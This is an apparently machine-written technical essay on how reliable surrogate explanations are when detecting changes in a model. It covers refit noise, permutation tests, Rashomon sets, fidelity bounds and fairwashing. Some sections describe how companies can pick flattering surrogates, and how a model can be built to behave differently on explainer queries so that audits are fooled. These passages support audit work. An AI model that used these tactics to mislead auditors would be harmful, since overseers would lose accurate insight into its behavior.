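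Trees with a formula in each leaf can vary in size as well as in their splits. Herbinger and colleagues studied these model-based trees, which divide the inputs into regions and fit a linear model in each. One of their methods, SLIM, produced trees with anywhere from 2 to 14 leaves over 100 runs when imitating a boosted-tree model (a sum of many small trees) of three-feature data. On new data, the surrogates still reproduced an average of 98% of the variance in the model's predictions (R² of 0.98). They simulated new data for each run and apparently retrained the target model too, so the range is wider than it would be if only the surrogate had been refit.

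Their results also suggest why some targets give more stable surrogates than others. In the simulation with 2 to 14 leaves, the effect of one feature changed smoothly with another, so many thresholds were almost equally good. In a second simulation, the effects changed abruptly between four regions, and SLIM, with a slightly different stopping rule, found exactly four leaves every time. Two other methods varied a lot on the second problem, although they had been steadier than SLIM on the first. An analyst therefore has to measure the refit baseline for the model and surrogate being studied, rather than use a figure from another study.

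The test for single splits applies only to greedy trees, but a similar approach works for any kind of surrogate. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) control the variation that comes from sampling inputs, which they call Monte Carlo variability. They generate many candidate surrogates, group those that use the same features in the same places, and keep the best of each group. Then they test whether the candidate with the lowest average error would still have the lowest on a new sample, and enlarge the sample if it might not. They warn that larger surrogates are much harder to stabilize, because a larger size limit allows more competing structures. *S-LIME* (2021) applies the same kind of test to LIME, a popular method that fits a surrogate around a single input.

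SHAP rankings vary between reruns too. SHAP works out how much each feature contributed to a prediction by comparing the model's outputs with and without it. A model can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a sample of other records, called the background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept each trained model fixed and computed every explanation five times, each time with a new background of 100 records. For a neural network that predicts whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on their debts, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. For the same type of network on a smaller German credit dataset, it differed in only 4.4%.

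Two runs gave entirely different top-three reasons for one applicant in the German data, who had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk. In the larger credit dataset, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three features differed from 49% to 19%. Hwang and colleagues caution that the software's seed does not control all of its internal sampling, so the background may not explain all of this variation. Sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a language model's internal activations, also depend on their random seed.

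### Refitting with the same inputs and the same seed

The simplest way to remove refit noise is to change only the target model. The analyst saves the sampled inputs, runs both versions of the model on them, and fits both trees with the same settings and seed. If the fitting program is deterministic, identical labels then give identical trees, so any difference between the trees proves that the model's output changed on at least one of the saved inputs.

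This also works for methods that draw more inputs as the tree grows. If the labels are the same, the splits are the same, so the same seed yields the same new inputs. The seed matters even for methods that draw no extra inputs, because some programs break ties between splits at random.

The proof assumes that the target model always gives the same output for the same input. Language models on shared servers often don't, even at temperature zero. The analyst should therefore start by running the old version twice on the saved inputs. If any labels differ between the two runs, a surrogate diff alone doesn't prove that the model changed.

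The size of a same-seed diff is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changed. Suppose a sample of 1,000 requests contains 50 on hazardous topics and 51 that ask for instructions, and the original filter refuses the ten that are both. The tree begins with "hazardous topic" because its gain is 0.0038, compared with 0.0037 for "asks for instructions". An update then makes the filter refuse one more request in the sample, a harmless one that asks for instructions. The gain for "asks for instructions" rises to 0.0045, while the gain for "hazardous topic" stays at 0.0038. The tree now begins with "asks for instructions", and every node below it is different. This update changed one label in 1,000 and rebuilt the whole tree, whereas the safety intervention in the earlier example changed about 40 labels in 1,000 and only removed one question.

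An analyst who has run both models on the same inputs can count the labels that differ, which is a better measure than comparing the trees. The count estimates the disagreement rate directly and detects every change that comparison could detect, as well as changes that leave the tree the same.

Fixing the seed also makes a result look more reliable than it is. The tree will come out the same every time, but it is still only one of many the procedure could have produced. Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem with summarizing SHAP's background records by clustering them. This made the explanations much more consistent between runs. But when they compared explanations of a decision tree with a reference based on all the training data, the top three features differed from the reference's in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for ordinary random backgrounds.

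### Comparing two groups of refits

The other approach is to let the refits vary and measure by how much. The analyst fits several surrogates to each version of the model, using newly sampled inputs and a new seed for each surrogate, and checks whether surrogates of different versions differ more than surrogates of the same version. A permutation test gives a p-value for this comparison. The example below uses five refits of each version.

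1. Choose a distance between surrogates, and compute it for all 45 pairs of the ten surrogates. Of these pairs, 25 are between the groups and 20 are within a group.
2. Compute T, the average distance between the groups minus the average distance within them.
3. Divide the same ten surrogates into two groups of five in every other possible way, and compute T each time. There are 252 ways to choose five from ten, but exchanging the two groups makes no difference, so there are 126 partitions.
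4. The p-value is the share of the 126 partitions for which T is at least as large as for the real one.

For example, let the distance be 0 if two trees begin with the same feature and 1 if they don't. Suppose all five old trees begin with "hazardous topic" and all five new ones with "asks for instructions". Then T is 1 − 0 = 1. No other partition gives a T that large, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest value possible with five refits of each version.

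Suppose that four of the five old trees begin with "hazardous topic", but only one of the five new ones does. Then 17 of the 25 pairs between the groups differ, as do 8 of the 20 pairs within them, so T is 0.68 − 0.40 = 0.28. Of the 126 partitions, 26 give a T at least this large, so p is 0.21, which is not clear evidence of a shift. If the proportions were the same with ten refits of each version, p would be about 0.02.

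A side-by-side picture shows one tree from before the change and one from after. There is only one way to divide two trees into two groups, so the p-value is always 1. Three refits of each version can be divided into two equal groups in ten ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.1, so reaching the usual 5% level takes at least four refits of each. If fitting the new version is impractical to repeat, an analyst can fit it once, refit the old version 19 times, and check which of the 20 surrogates is farthest on average from the rest. If nothing has changed, each surrogate is equally likely to be the farthest, so the new one has a 1 in 20 chance.

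The test shuffles whole surrogates because the 45 distances are not independent. A single odd tree affects nine of them. Hwang and colleagues make the same point about their own comparisons, in which five runs give ten pairs. A t-test that treated the 25 between-group and 20 within-group distances as independent would overstate the evidence.

### Why the surrogates need not be faithful

A surrogate depends on its target model only through the model's outputs, so the permutation test can detect a change even when the surrogates imitate their targets badly. If the two versions give identical outputs, all ten surrogates are independent draws from one distribution, so every partition into five "before" and five "after" is equally likely to be the real one. The p-value therefore falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time, regardless of the surrogates' fidelity. The same reasoning holds for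 a model that samples its outputs, if both versions have the same probabilities for every output.

Low fidelity reduces the chance of detecting a real change. If every surrogate of both versions is "always answer", every distance is zero, T is zero for every partition, and p is 1. Unstable surrogates also reduce that chance, because large distances within the groups hide a difference between the groups. The adaptive sampling described above therefore makes the test more sensitive, though the test is valid without it.

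The argument requires that the two groups differ only in the target model, and analysts can easily break this condition. Suppose someone saves 10,000 outputs of the old model and fits five trees to that file with different seeds, then does the same for the new model. The five trees in each group share their data, so they resemble one another more than they would if each had a fresh sample. The test could then reject equality for two identical models. Changing the software version, depth limit or input distribution between the two groups would have a similar effect. If the model runs on a shared server, the analyst should alternate between the old and new models so that a busy hour affects both groups equally.

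The analyst has to choose a distance before seeing the results, and that choice determines which changes the test is likely to find. One option is the share of a fixed set of inputs on which two surrogates give different outputs, which ignores rearrangements that have no effect on behavior. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) compares structure instead. It pairs up the paths of two trees so that the total difference is as small as possible, and proves that this total is a proper metric. Herbinger and colleagues use the Rand index, the share of input pairs for which two trees agree on whether both inputs belong in the same leaf. The choice can matter a great deal. In Hwang and colleagues' data, the numerical distance between two SHAP explanations almost never exceeded the reference level they had set, even where the top three features changed in half of the comparisons.

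With very stable surrogates, even a tiny change in the model can produce a small p-value. In the earlier filter example, 5% of requests are hazardous and 5.2% ask for instructions. If an update makes the filter refuse another three requests in every 10,000, all of them harmless requests for instructions, the gain for "asks for instructions" rises from 0.0036 to 0.0039 and overtakes the gain for "hazardous topic", which stays at 0.0038. With a few million samples per tree, practically every old tree would begin with "hazardous topic" and practically every new tree with "asks for instructions". The test would correctly give p = 0.008, even though the two filters agree on 99.97% of requests.

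## Different surrogates that fit the same model equally well

With enough samples, a fitting procedure may return the same tree every time, even though other trees may imitate the target model just as well. A small refit baseline therefore cannot establish premise 3 of the argument, that a surrogate diff does not come from an arbitrary choice among such trees.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. (In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.) The Rashomon set contains all the models that do so. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, define it as

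R(F, D) = {f in F : Obj(f, D) ≤ Obj(f*, D) + ε}.

F is a class of models, such as all trees of depth three or less, D is the dataset, and f* is the best model in the class. Obj is the objective to minimize, here the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. The analyst chooses the tolerance ε. Some researchers use a relative tolerance instead, so a model belongs to the set if its objective is within, say, 5% of the best.

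When the models are surrogates, the labels in D are the target model's outputs, so a surrogate's error rate is one minus its fidelity.

Two equally good explanations can differ for three reasons. Their trees may represent the same function with different splits. The surrogates may compute different functions but be equally faithful to the same target model, because they make errors on different inputs. Or the target models may differ but be equally accurate, as can happen when a developer retrains a model with a new seed.

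### Two trees for one function

A tree can split on the topic first or on instructions first and give the same outputs either way, as the refits of the original filter showed. McTavish and colleagues call such trees predictively equivalent.

Any measure of feature importance calculated from a tree's splits depends on their order. Gini importance, for example, credits each feature with the total gain of its splits. If the filter's tree begins with "hazardous topic", the topic gets a gain of 0.0038 and "asks for instructions" gets the remaining 0.016, so the topic accounts for 19% of the total. If 5.2% of requests ask for instructions and the tree begins with that question, the topic accounts for 82%. Someone comparing the two importance charts would think the filter had come to rely on the topic four times as much. McTavish and colleagues also fitted three equivalent trees to simulated data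 in which ten of twelve features mattered. Each feature's importance varied widely between trees, and some features that mattered scored almost as low as the two that did not.

To find out how common equivalent trees are, they listed every near-optimal tree of depth at most three for four datasets, using a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a tolerance of 0.02. Some trees had pointless splits, which lead to two leaves with the same output. The table shows averages over five subsets of each dataset.

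| Data | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest after prison) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting a coupon) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumors) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

There were about six trees for each distinct function on COMPAS and twelve on Coupon. Most of this duplication comes from pointless splits, which are easy to spot and remove. The rest is harder to spot because the trees look like different sets of rules.

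McTavish and colleagues detect equivalent trees by turning each tree into a logical formula. For the filter, this works as follows.

1. For each leaf that refuses, write down the conditions on the path to it, joined by AND.
2. Join the results for all these leaves by OR.
3. Shorten the formula as much as possible with the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard procedure from the 1950s.
4. Do the same for the leaves that answer.

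Both versions of the filter's tree give the rule "hazardous AND instructions" for refusals. For answers, the tree that starts with the topic gives "not hazardous, OR hazardous AND no instructions", while the other gives "no instructions, OR instructions AND not hazardous". Both rules for answers simplify to "not hazardous OR no instructions", so the trees are equivalent.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, point out that the shortest formula isn't always unique, and give a function of four yes/no variables that has two. A program that breaks such ties inconsistently could report that two equivalent trees are different, which would be a false alarm in a surrogate diff, but it would never report that two different trees are equivalent. McTavish and colleagues require their program to be deterministic for this reason, but Marques-Silva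 and Ignatiev doubt that anyone can formally guarantee it. The Blake canonical form is a unique formula that lists every minimal set of conditions that is enough to fix the output. But Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct a family of trees with 6r + 3 nodes for which this list has at least 2^r entries, so a tree with 183 nodes can need more than a billion.

Their own check, which needs no formulas, pairs each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different output, and tests whether any input could follow both. The trees are equivalent exactly when no such input exists. The check runs in time polynomial in the sizes of the trees. For the two versions of the filter's tree, only four pairs of paths end in different outputs, and the conditions along the two paths in each pair contradict each other, so the trees are equivalent.

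The check is also useful when the trees do give different outputs. In the tree for the original filter, hazardous requests that don't ask for instructions lead to an answer. In the tree fitted after the safety intervention, all hazardous requests lead to a refusal. Hazardous requests that don't ask for instructions therefore follow both paths, and they are exactly the ones that the two trees treat differently. Instead of a picture of two trees, an analyst could publish a list of such pairs of paths with the share of inputs that falls under each, which would leave out differences in layout.

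Two trees are logically equivalent only if they agree on every conceivable input, including combinations of features that never occur. Suppose that in real traffic every request for instructions contains the word "how" and no other request does. Two trees that differ only in which of these features they use would give the same result on all real requests, but they would not be logically equivalent. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) uses a looser criterion, counting two trees as the same if they give identical predictions on a fixed test set. For a dataset on home-equity credit, 5,497 near-optimal trees gave only 347 different lists of predictions on 2,615 test records. For an artificial dataset designed to have many competing models, 6,573 trees gave 1,373 different lists. The number of trees was capped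 at about 5,000, so the tree counts don't measure the size of the full Rashomon sets.

Trees that agree on a test set may still disagree on inputs outside it, so here too the analyst should sample hazardous requests separately.

### Different functions with the same fidelity

Removing duplicates still leaves 2,135 different functions on COMPAS. A variant of the filter shows how two different functions can fit equally well. This filter refuses hazardous requests that either ask for instructions or name a chemical. Each kind makes up 0.5% of all requests, and no hazardous request does both. Many harmless requests also do one or the other. A tree with three leaves can use the topic and only one of the other two features. The two possible trees each miss half of the refusals and have a fidelity of 99.5%, but they have no refusals in common.

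Someone who sees the first tree would conclude that the filter refuses to give instructions, while someone who sees the second would conclude that it refuses to discuss chemicals, and each would be half right. If requests for instructions were slightly more common, a greedy algorithm with enough samples would choose the first tree every time. The refit baseline would then be zero, and nobody would find out about the second tree. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of surrogates in science and engineering, also warns that equally accurate surrogates of one system can attribute its behavior to entirely different features.

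Several programs can list the competing trees. This is difficult because even with only 20 yes/no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four. TreeFARMS, which McTavish and colleagues used, calculates the best objective that any completion of a partial tree could reach, and abandons the partial tree if even that is outside the tolerance. It doesn't produce the trees in order of quality, so a user who stops it early may miss the best ones.

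*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lists the trees from best to worst. It keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split and combines them as needed. If the best subtree on each side has an objective of 0.10, the best combination has 0.20. The next candidates pair the best subtree on one side with the second best on the other, for example 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 and 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. The program outputs the tree at 0.42 and saves the one at 0.50 for later. The user can stop at any point and have the best trees so far. Stopping early is often necessary, because with ten features and a depth of four the set can contain more than 10¹² trees.

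*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, which is faster than the exact programs but can miss some trees. Before exploring a split, PRAXIS quickly builds one good subtree on each side, and drops the split if the two together exceed the tolerance. It can drop a split wrongly because better subtrees may exist, but in tests it regularly recovered almost the whole set. With a suitable fast method for building those subtrees, its running time per tree found is polynomial, whereas the exact programs can take exponential time per tree.

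Repeatedly refitting a tree to resampled data is a poor substitute for these programs. Heile and colleagues report that earlier studies using this method missed many members of the set, even with an optimal algorithm for each fit. Refitting a surrogate to new samples is much the same procedure, so a hundred refits show what one fitting method tends to produce and may leave out many trees that imitate the target model equally well.

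All the counts in this section so far come from trees fitted to recorded outcomes, such as whether a tumor was malignant, rather than to another model's outputs, so applying them to surrogates is an inference. The same programs will run on a target model's outputs, but the counts could be quite different. Real outcomes are noisy, because two people with the same features may have different outcomes, and this noise makes ties between models more likely. A deterministic target model has no such noise, so there may be fewer surrogates that fit it equally well. But a small tree can't reproduce everything a complicated model does, and the three-leaf example shows that this alone can produce a tie.

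The settings would also need to change. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the exact three-leaf copy of the original filter has an objective of 0.03. A single-leaf tree that answers every request is wrong 1% of the time, so its objective is 0.02, which makes it the best surrogate under these settings. When the behavior of interest is rare, both the penalty and the tolerance have to be well below its frequency.

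### When the target models differ but are equally accurate

Retraining can produce a model that is as accurate as the old one but relies on different features, so a difference between the two models' explanations could reflect a real change. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, checked whether such differences in explanations correspond to anything in the models. They trained 85 models on Californian house prices and 85 on red wine data, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 housing models and 27 wine models. They explained each model's predictions with both SHAP and LIME.

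Nobody knows the correct explanation of these models, so they used metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should, without needing to know which outputs are correct. One of their five tests applies when the explainer gives two models different top features. Each model should then react more strongly than the other to a small change in its own top feature.

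With SHAP, 76% of the applicable pairs failed this test on the housing data and 66% on the wine data. With LIME, 72% failed on the housing data. If the top features were meaningless and the two comparisons were independent, 75% of pairs would fail, because both comparisons would be right by chance only a quarter of the time. The explanations that disagreed were therefore hardly better than chance at showing how the models differed. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such disagreements are often artifacts of the explainer.

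The test applied to only a small share of pairs because the models usually had the same top feature. The share was 10% for SHAP on housing, 12% for SHAP on wine, 3% for LIME on housing, and under 1% for LIME on wine, which was too few to give a failure rate. Spieker and colleagues caution that they used just 50 test inputs per dataset, that the results depend on how much they changed each feature, and that the changes may have created unrealistic inputs. They don't treat every failure as a fault in the explainer.

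The test, as Spieker and colleagues word it, can also fail a pair of correct explanations. Suppose changing the first model's top feature moves the first model's prediction by 10 and the second's by 3, while changing the second model's top feature moves the predictions by 8 and 5, respectively. Each explanation correctly identifies the feature that matters most to its model, but the pair fails because the first model reacts more strongly to both features.

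The same explanations did much better when judged one model at a time. On housing, changing the top-ranked feature moved the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one in 94% of cases, for both SHAP and LIME. On wine, the figures were 74% for SHAP and 80% for LIME. This is an easier test, but it suggests that an explanation can be a fair guide to one model even when the difference between two explanations is mostly noise. SHAP and LIME are not global surrogates, so the failure rates don't carry over to trees, but the test behind those rates does. If the new tree begins with a different feature from the old one, an analyst can change the new tree's first feature in real inputs and see whether the new model's predictions move more than the old model's.

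### Choosing a surrogate on purpose

A company that wants its model to look good can search the Rashomon set for a flattering surrogate. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false impression that a company's models are fair. They wrote a program, LaundryML, to show how easily it can be done. Its surrogates are rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules that apply in order. It looks for lists that minimize

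(1 − β) × misclassification + β × unfairness + λK.

Misclassification is the share of people for whom the list disagrees with the target model, and K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often they get a positive prediction. A higher β puts more weight on low unfairness. After finding the best list, the program forbids one of its conditions and searches again, repeating this until it has 50 lists. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the target model, Aïvodji and colleagues picked the one with the highest fidelity.

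They first tried this on a random forest that predicts whether an American adult earns more than $50,000. The forest's unfairness between men and women was 0.13, compared with 0.058 for the list they picked, which agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. Gender was the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the list. For a forest that predicts reoffending, unfairness between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which an auditor might well reject.

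In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with more kinds of models and four measures of unfairness. Logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as their target models had a fidelity above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit-card defaults. The credit-card result is weaker evidence because the target models' unfairness was at most 0.04. On COMPAS, the target models' unfairness was between 0.14 and 0.31, so the surrogates hid a large gap, though at a lower fidelity.

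The surrogates also worked on people whose data had not been used to fit them, and on other models. One had a fidelity of 95% to the neural network it imitated, and of 93% to 95% to three other types of model trained on the same income data. Its unfairness had to stay below 0.05, but the network's own was only about 0.06, so this example is better evidence of transfer than of concealment. Aïvodji and colleagues treat the other models as stand-ins for an updated model, and conclude that a change in fidelity after an update is not a reliable sign of fairwashing. All four models had an accuracy of 85% or 86%, so they probably agreed about most people. Switching between them is therefore a reasonable imitation of routine retraining, but not of an intervention meant to change the model's behavior.

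In a user study, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019, *How do I fool you?*) found that misleading surrogate explanations with high fidelity to a model could manipulate how much domain experts trusted it.

A company can therefore present a new surrogate without changing its model. The vendor of the filter that refuses both instructions and chemicals could publish the tree about instructions one year and the tree about chemicals the next. Both trees have a fidelity of 99.5%, but the diff between them would appear to show a new safety policy.

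A company can also change its model and keep the old surrogate. If the original filter breaks and stops refusing any requests, the old tree still agrees with it on 99% of them. The company could keep publishing that tree with an accurate fidelity score, even though the safeguard it describes no longer works.

An analyst can also choose surrogates by their result without any bad intentions, for example by trying several depths and seeds and then presenting the pair of trees that shows the effect of an intervention most clearly.

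A dishonest developer can also build a model to deceive the explainer. SHAP and LIME query a model on artificial inputs, and the developer can make the model behave differently on those. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, reproduced an attack of this kind. Their models based decisions about real people on race or gender alone, but used a harmless feature on artificial inputs so that the explainers would report that feature.

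Their method for catching this, AXE, uses only real inputs. For each person, it takes the features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the people in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone. The explanation gets a high score if the model's outputs for these neighbors predict its output for the person. In all ten comparisons on lending and crime data, AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones. Of two older measures, which are based on how the output changes when features are changed, one failed in three of the ten comparisons and the other in seven.

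The conditions were favorable because each model used only one feature and each explanation pointed to only one. A harmless feature that closely tracked race would also predict the outputs well and might get a high score. AXE also evaluates explanations of individual predictions, not surrogate trees. But the same trick could also mislead surrogates fitted to artificial inputs, like those of Bastani and colleagues, so an auditor should measure their fidelity on real inputs too.

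### Leaving less room for choice

Logical formulas and the path-by-path check fully handle the case where two trees compute the same function. Both take little enough compute to run on any small tree, so there is little reason to publish a surrogate diff without them. They can't help when equally faithful surrogates compute different functions, which is the case fairwashing exploits.

An analyst can compare whole Rashomon sets instead of single trees. Edelhertz and colleagues note that changing the data doesn't change a tree, only whether it belongs to the set. The analyst can therefore list the near-optimal surrogate trees for the old and new models and check whether any tree is on both lists. If one is, it could have served as the surrogate for both models, and a difference between two other trees may just reflect which ones the analyst picked. If none is, any choice of surrogates from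 the two lists would have shown a change.

Whether the comparison detects the intervention depends on the tolerance. The original filter and its safer successor disagree on 4% of requests. If the tolerance is half a percentage point, with no leaf penalty, no tree can be close enough to both filters, so the two sets share no trees. If the tolerance is five points, the tree that refuses all hazardous requests belongs to both sets, and the comparison does not detect the intervention.

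Equivalent trees should be removed from the sets before counting how many trees use a feature. Otherwise, a function represented by many equivalent trees is counted many times. McTavish and colleagues tested this on simulated data with known feature importances, using a method that averages importance over the whole Rashomon set. Removing equivalent trees brought the estimates more than a fifth closer to the true values.

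The trees in a Rashomon set can also vote on each prediction. Edelhertz and colleagues measured how often predictions changed when they removed part of the training data. On the home-equity data, the average rate was 4.1% for a single tree and 0.5% for a vote of the Rashomon set. An ordinary vote of trees fitted to random subsets did equally well. On their artificial data, predictions from the ordinary vote changed less on average than those from the Rashomon set. But a person cannot read a vote among dozens of trees, so the vote can only support a surrogate diff, not replace the trees.

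Aïvodji and colleagues propose reporting the range of a property across all surrogates above a given fidelity. They find the lower end by minimizing unfairness while limiting how far the surrogate can depart from the target model. In their 2021 experiments, the range was wider on the income data than on COMPAS, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on the income data. To assess an intervention, one would compute the range before and after it. If unfairness ranges from 0.05 to 0.17 across surrogates of the old model and from 0.04 to 0.15 across surrogates of the new one, a fall from 0.16 to 0.05 between two published surrogates is no evidence that the model became fairer.

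An auditor with access to the target model can measure unfairness directly from its outputs, though, so there is little reason to infer it from a surrogate. The range is more useful for claims that depend on the surrogate's form, such as that the model ignores a feature or applies a rule. An analyst could report the share of distinct near-optimal surrogates that contain the rule before and after the intervention.

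*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes another check, which compares a surrogate's fidelity across groups of people. A surrogate that hides discrimination must disagree with the target model in some cases, and those cases may be concentrated in one group. Any imperfect surrogate will show some difference between groups, and according to the paper, nobody can rule out fairwashing completely.

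If an independent auditor fits the surrogates, the company can't pick a flattering one. The auditor should fix the class of surrogates, the size limit, the input distribution and the seeds before seeing either version of the model. This also prevents the auditor from choosing surrogates for the explanations they give, though many others may still fit equally well.

The auditor also needs its own inputs. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) reviews ways of deceiving an audit through the data, including selecting a sample that looks fair but stays close to the true distribution. Some companies might also run a different model during the audit. An auditor that fits surrogates to a file of inputs and outputs from the company has no protection against either tactic, however carefully it chooses the fitting procedure.

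## How faithful a surrogate must be for its changes to count

Even an independent auditor with its own inputs will usually get surrogates that are wrong on some of those inputs. Premise 4 requires the surrogates to be faithful to their target models on the inputs where they differ. This faithfulness matters when someone infers the size or content of a change from a single pair of surrogates, but the permutation test on groups of refits can detect a change without it.

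### The fidelity bound

Let f₀ and f₁ be the target model before and after the intervention, and let s₀ and s₁ be their surrogates. Let d(a, b) be the disagreement rate between any two of these four models. The surrogates' error rates are then e₀ = d(f₀, s₀) and e₁ = d(f₁, s₁).

1. Take any input on which f₀ and f₁ give different outputs, and line up the outputs of f₀, s₀, s₁ and f₁ in that order. The two ends differ, so at least one pair of neighbors must differ. Either s₀ is wrong about f₀, or the surrogates disagree, or s₁ is wrong about f₁.
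2. The models therefore disagree on at most the sum of these three shares: d(f₀, f₁) ≤ e₀ + d(s₀, s₁) + e₁.
3. Line up the outputs of s₀, f₀, f₁ and s₁ instead. The same reasoning gives d(s₀, s₁) ≤ e₀ + d(f₀, f₁) + e₁.
4. Together, the two results give |d(f₀, f₁) − d(s₀, s₁)| ≤ e₀ + e₁.

Steps 2 and 3 are the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

Suppose that surrogates s₀ and s₁ each have 95% fidelity to their own models and disagree with each other on 12% of inputs. Their error rates add up to 10%, so the models disagree on between 2% and 22% of inputs. Both extremes can occur with 100 requests that each model either answers or refuses. If s₀ is wrong on five of the 12 requests where the surrogates disagree and s₁ is wrong on another five, the models agree on those ten and disagree on only two. If the surrogates are right about all 12 and make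 their ten errors on ten other requests, the models disagree on 22.

The true figure will often be nearer the middle of the range. With only two possible outputs, the errors cancel on any input where both surrogates are wrong, and surrogates of the same type probably share many of their errors. But an analyst can confirm this only by running both models on the same inputs, which would also let them count the models' disagreements directly.

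Comparing two surrogates proves that their models differ only if the surrogates disagree on a larger share of inputs than their combined error rate. The surrogates can also understate a real change by up to that rate, so a change is certain to be detected only if its size is more than twice the combined error rate.

| Fidelity of each surrogate | Surrogates must disagree on more than | Sure to reveal a change of more than |
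|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 4% |
| 95% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 40% |
| 80% | 40% | 80% |

The safety intervention in the filter example flipped 4% of outputs, so even two surrogates with 99% fidelity might not be enough to prove that the model had changed. Two trees with 95.9% fidelity, matching Craven and Shavlik's best, would have to disagree on more than 8.2% of inputs to prove a change.

These figures also hold only if the analyst knows the three rates exactly. With 1,000 test inputs, the margins of error at 95% confidence are about 2 percentage points for a disagreement rate of 12% and 1.4 points for each error rate of 5%. Allowing for all three margins reduces the lower limit in the example above from 2% to zero.

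Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a similar inequality to guarantee that a neural network's error rate on new data is below some limit. This is hard to prove directly for large networks, so they prove a limit for a simpler surrogate and add to it the measured disagreement between the two models. They measure this disagreement on inputs that weren't used in training, and they need a larger allowance if they also use those inputs to choose the surrogate. The same caution applies to a surrogate diff. If an analyst fits 50 trees and keeps the one with the highest fidelity on a test sample, that fidelity is probably too high, and the analyst should measure it again on fresh inputs.

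### Every rate has to come from the same inputs

The bound fails if its rates come from different input distributions. Suppose an analyst measures a fidelity of 99% for both surrogates on all traffic, then finds that the surrogates disagree on 20% of hazardous requests. Subtracting the two 1% error rates would suggest that the models disagree on at least 18% of hazardous requests. But a surrogate that is wrong on 1% of all traffic can be wrong on 20% of hazardous requests. One surrogate's errors could therefore account for the whole difference, even if the models treat every hazardous request identically.

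Surrogates fitted to artificial inputs raise the same problem. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) generated artificial records by adding random noise to real ones from a census dataset. About 73% of them were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses, and preserving the correlations between features did not help. A fidelity score computed on such records may not hold for real people, though impossible records don't necessarily make a surrogate inaccurate.

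In another experiment, Burger fitted local surrogates to a random forest and tested them all on real records. The average squared error was 0.017 for surrogates fitted to the inputs that LIME generates by default, and 0.006 for surrogates fitted to real records near the one being explained. The two sets of inputs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference made the first group of surrogates less faithful.

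### An unchanged surrogate for a changed model

A surrogate can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when the model changes. A minimum leaf size, which is a common setting, can cause this. Mairhöfer and colleagues kept their surrogate trees small by requiring each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training records. In the filter example, only 5% of requests are on hazardous topics and about as many ask for instructions, so a tree under this rule can't split on either feature. It has a single leaf, which predicts "answer" for every request.

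This tree has a fidelity of 99% before the intervention, because the original filter refuses 1% of requests. After the intervention, the filter refuses 5%, the best permitted tree is still "always answer", and its fidelity is 95%. The surrogate diff is empty, even though the filter now refuses all the hazardous requests it used to answer. Both fidelity scores are as high as those researchers usually report for good surrogates.

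The bound is still correct here. The surrogates disagree on 0% of requests and their error rates add up to 6%, so the models disagree on at most 6%. But hazardous requests make up less than 6% of all traffic, so the bound doesn't rule out disagreement on every one of them, even though someone who sees two identical trees with high fidelity may be reassured.

The drop in fidelity is better evidence of a change than the trees are. If the same surrogate s is used for both versions, the triangle inequality also gives d(f₀, f₁) ≥ |e₁ − e₀|. A drop from 99% to 95% therefore proves that at least 4% of outputs changed, which is the true figure. An analyst can always run this check by testing the old surrogate on the new model, even if the new model has its own surrogate.

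But it can miss changes that cancel out. The always-answer tree is 99% faithful both to the original filter and to the earlier example's update that refuses a different, harmless 1% of requests, so neither the tree nor its fidelity reveals the swap.

### Why average fidelity hides rare behavior

A surrogate's overall error is the average of its errors in each region of inputs, weighted by each region's share of the traffic. After the intervention, the always-answer tree is wrong on all of the hazardous requests and none of the harmless ones, so its overall error is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 5%. Safety training usually targets behavior that is rare in ordinary use, so overall error gives the least weight to the inputs that matter most.

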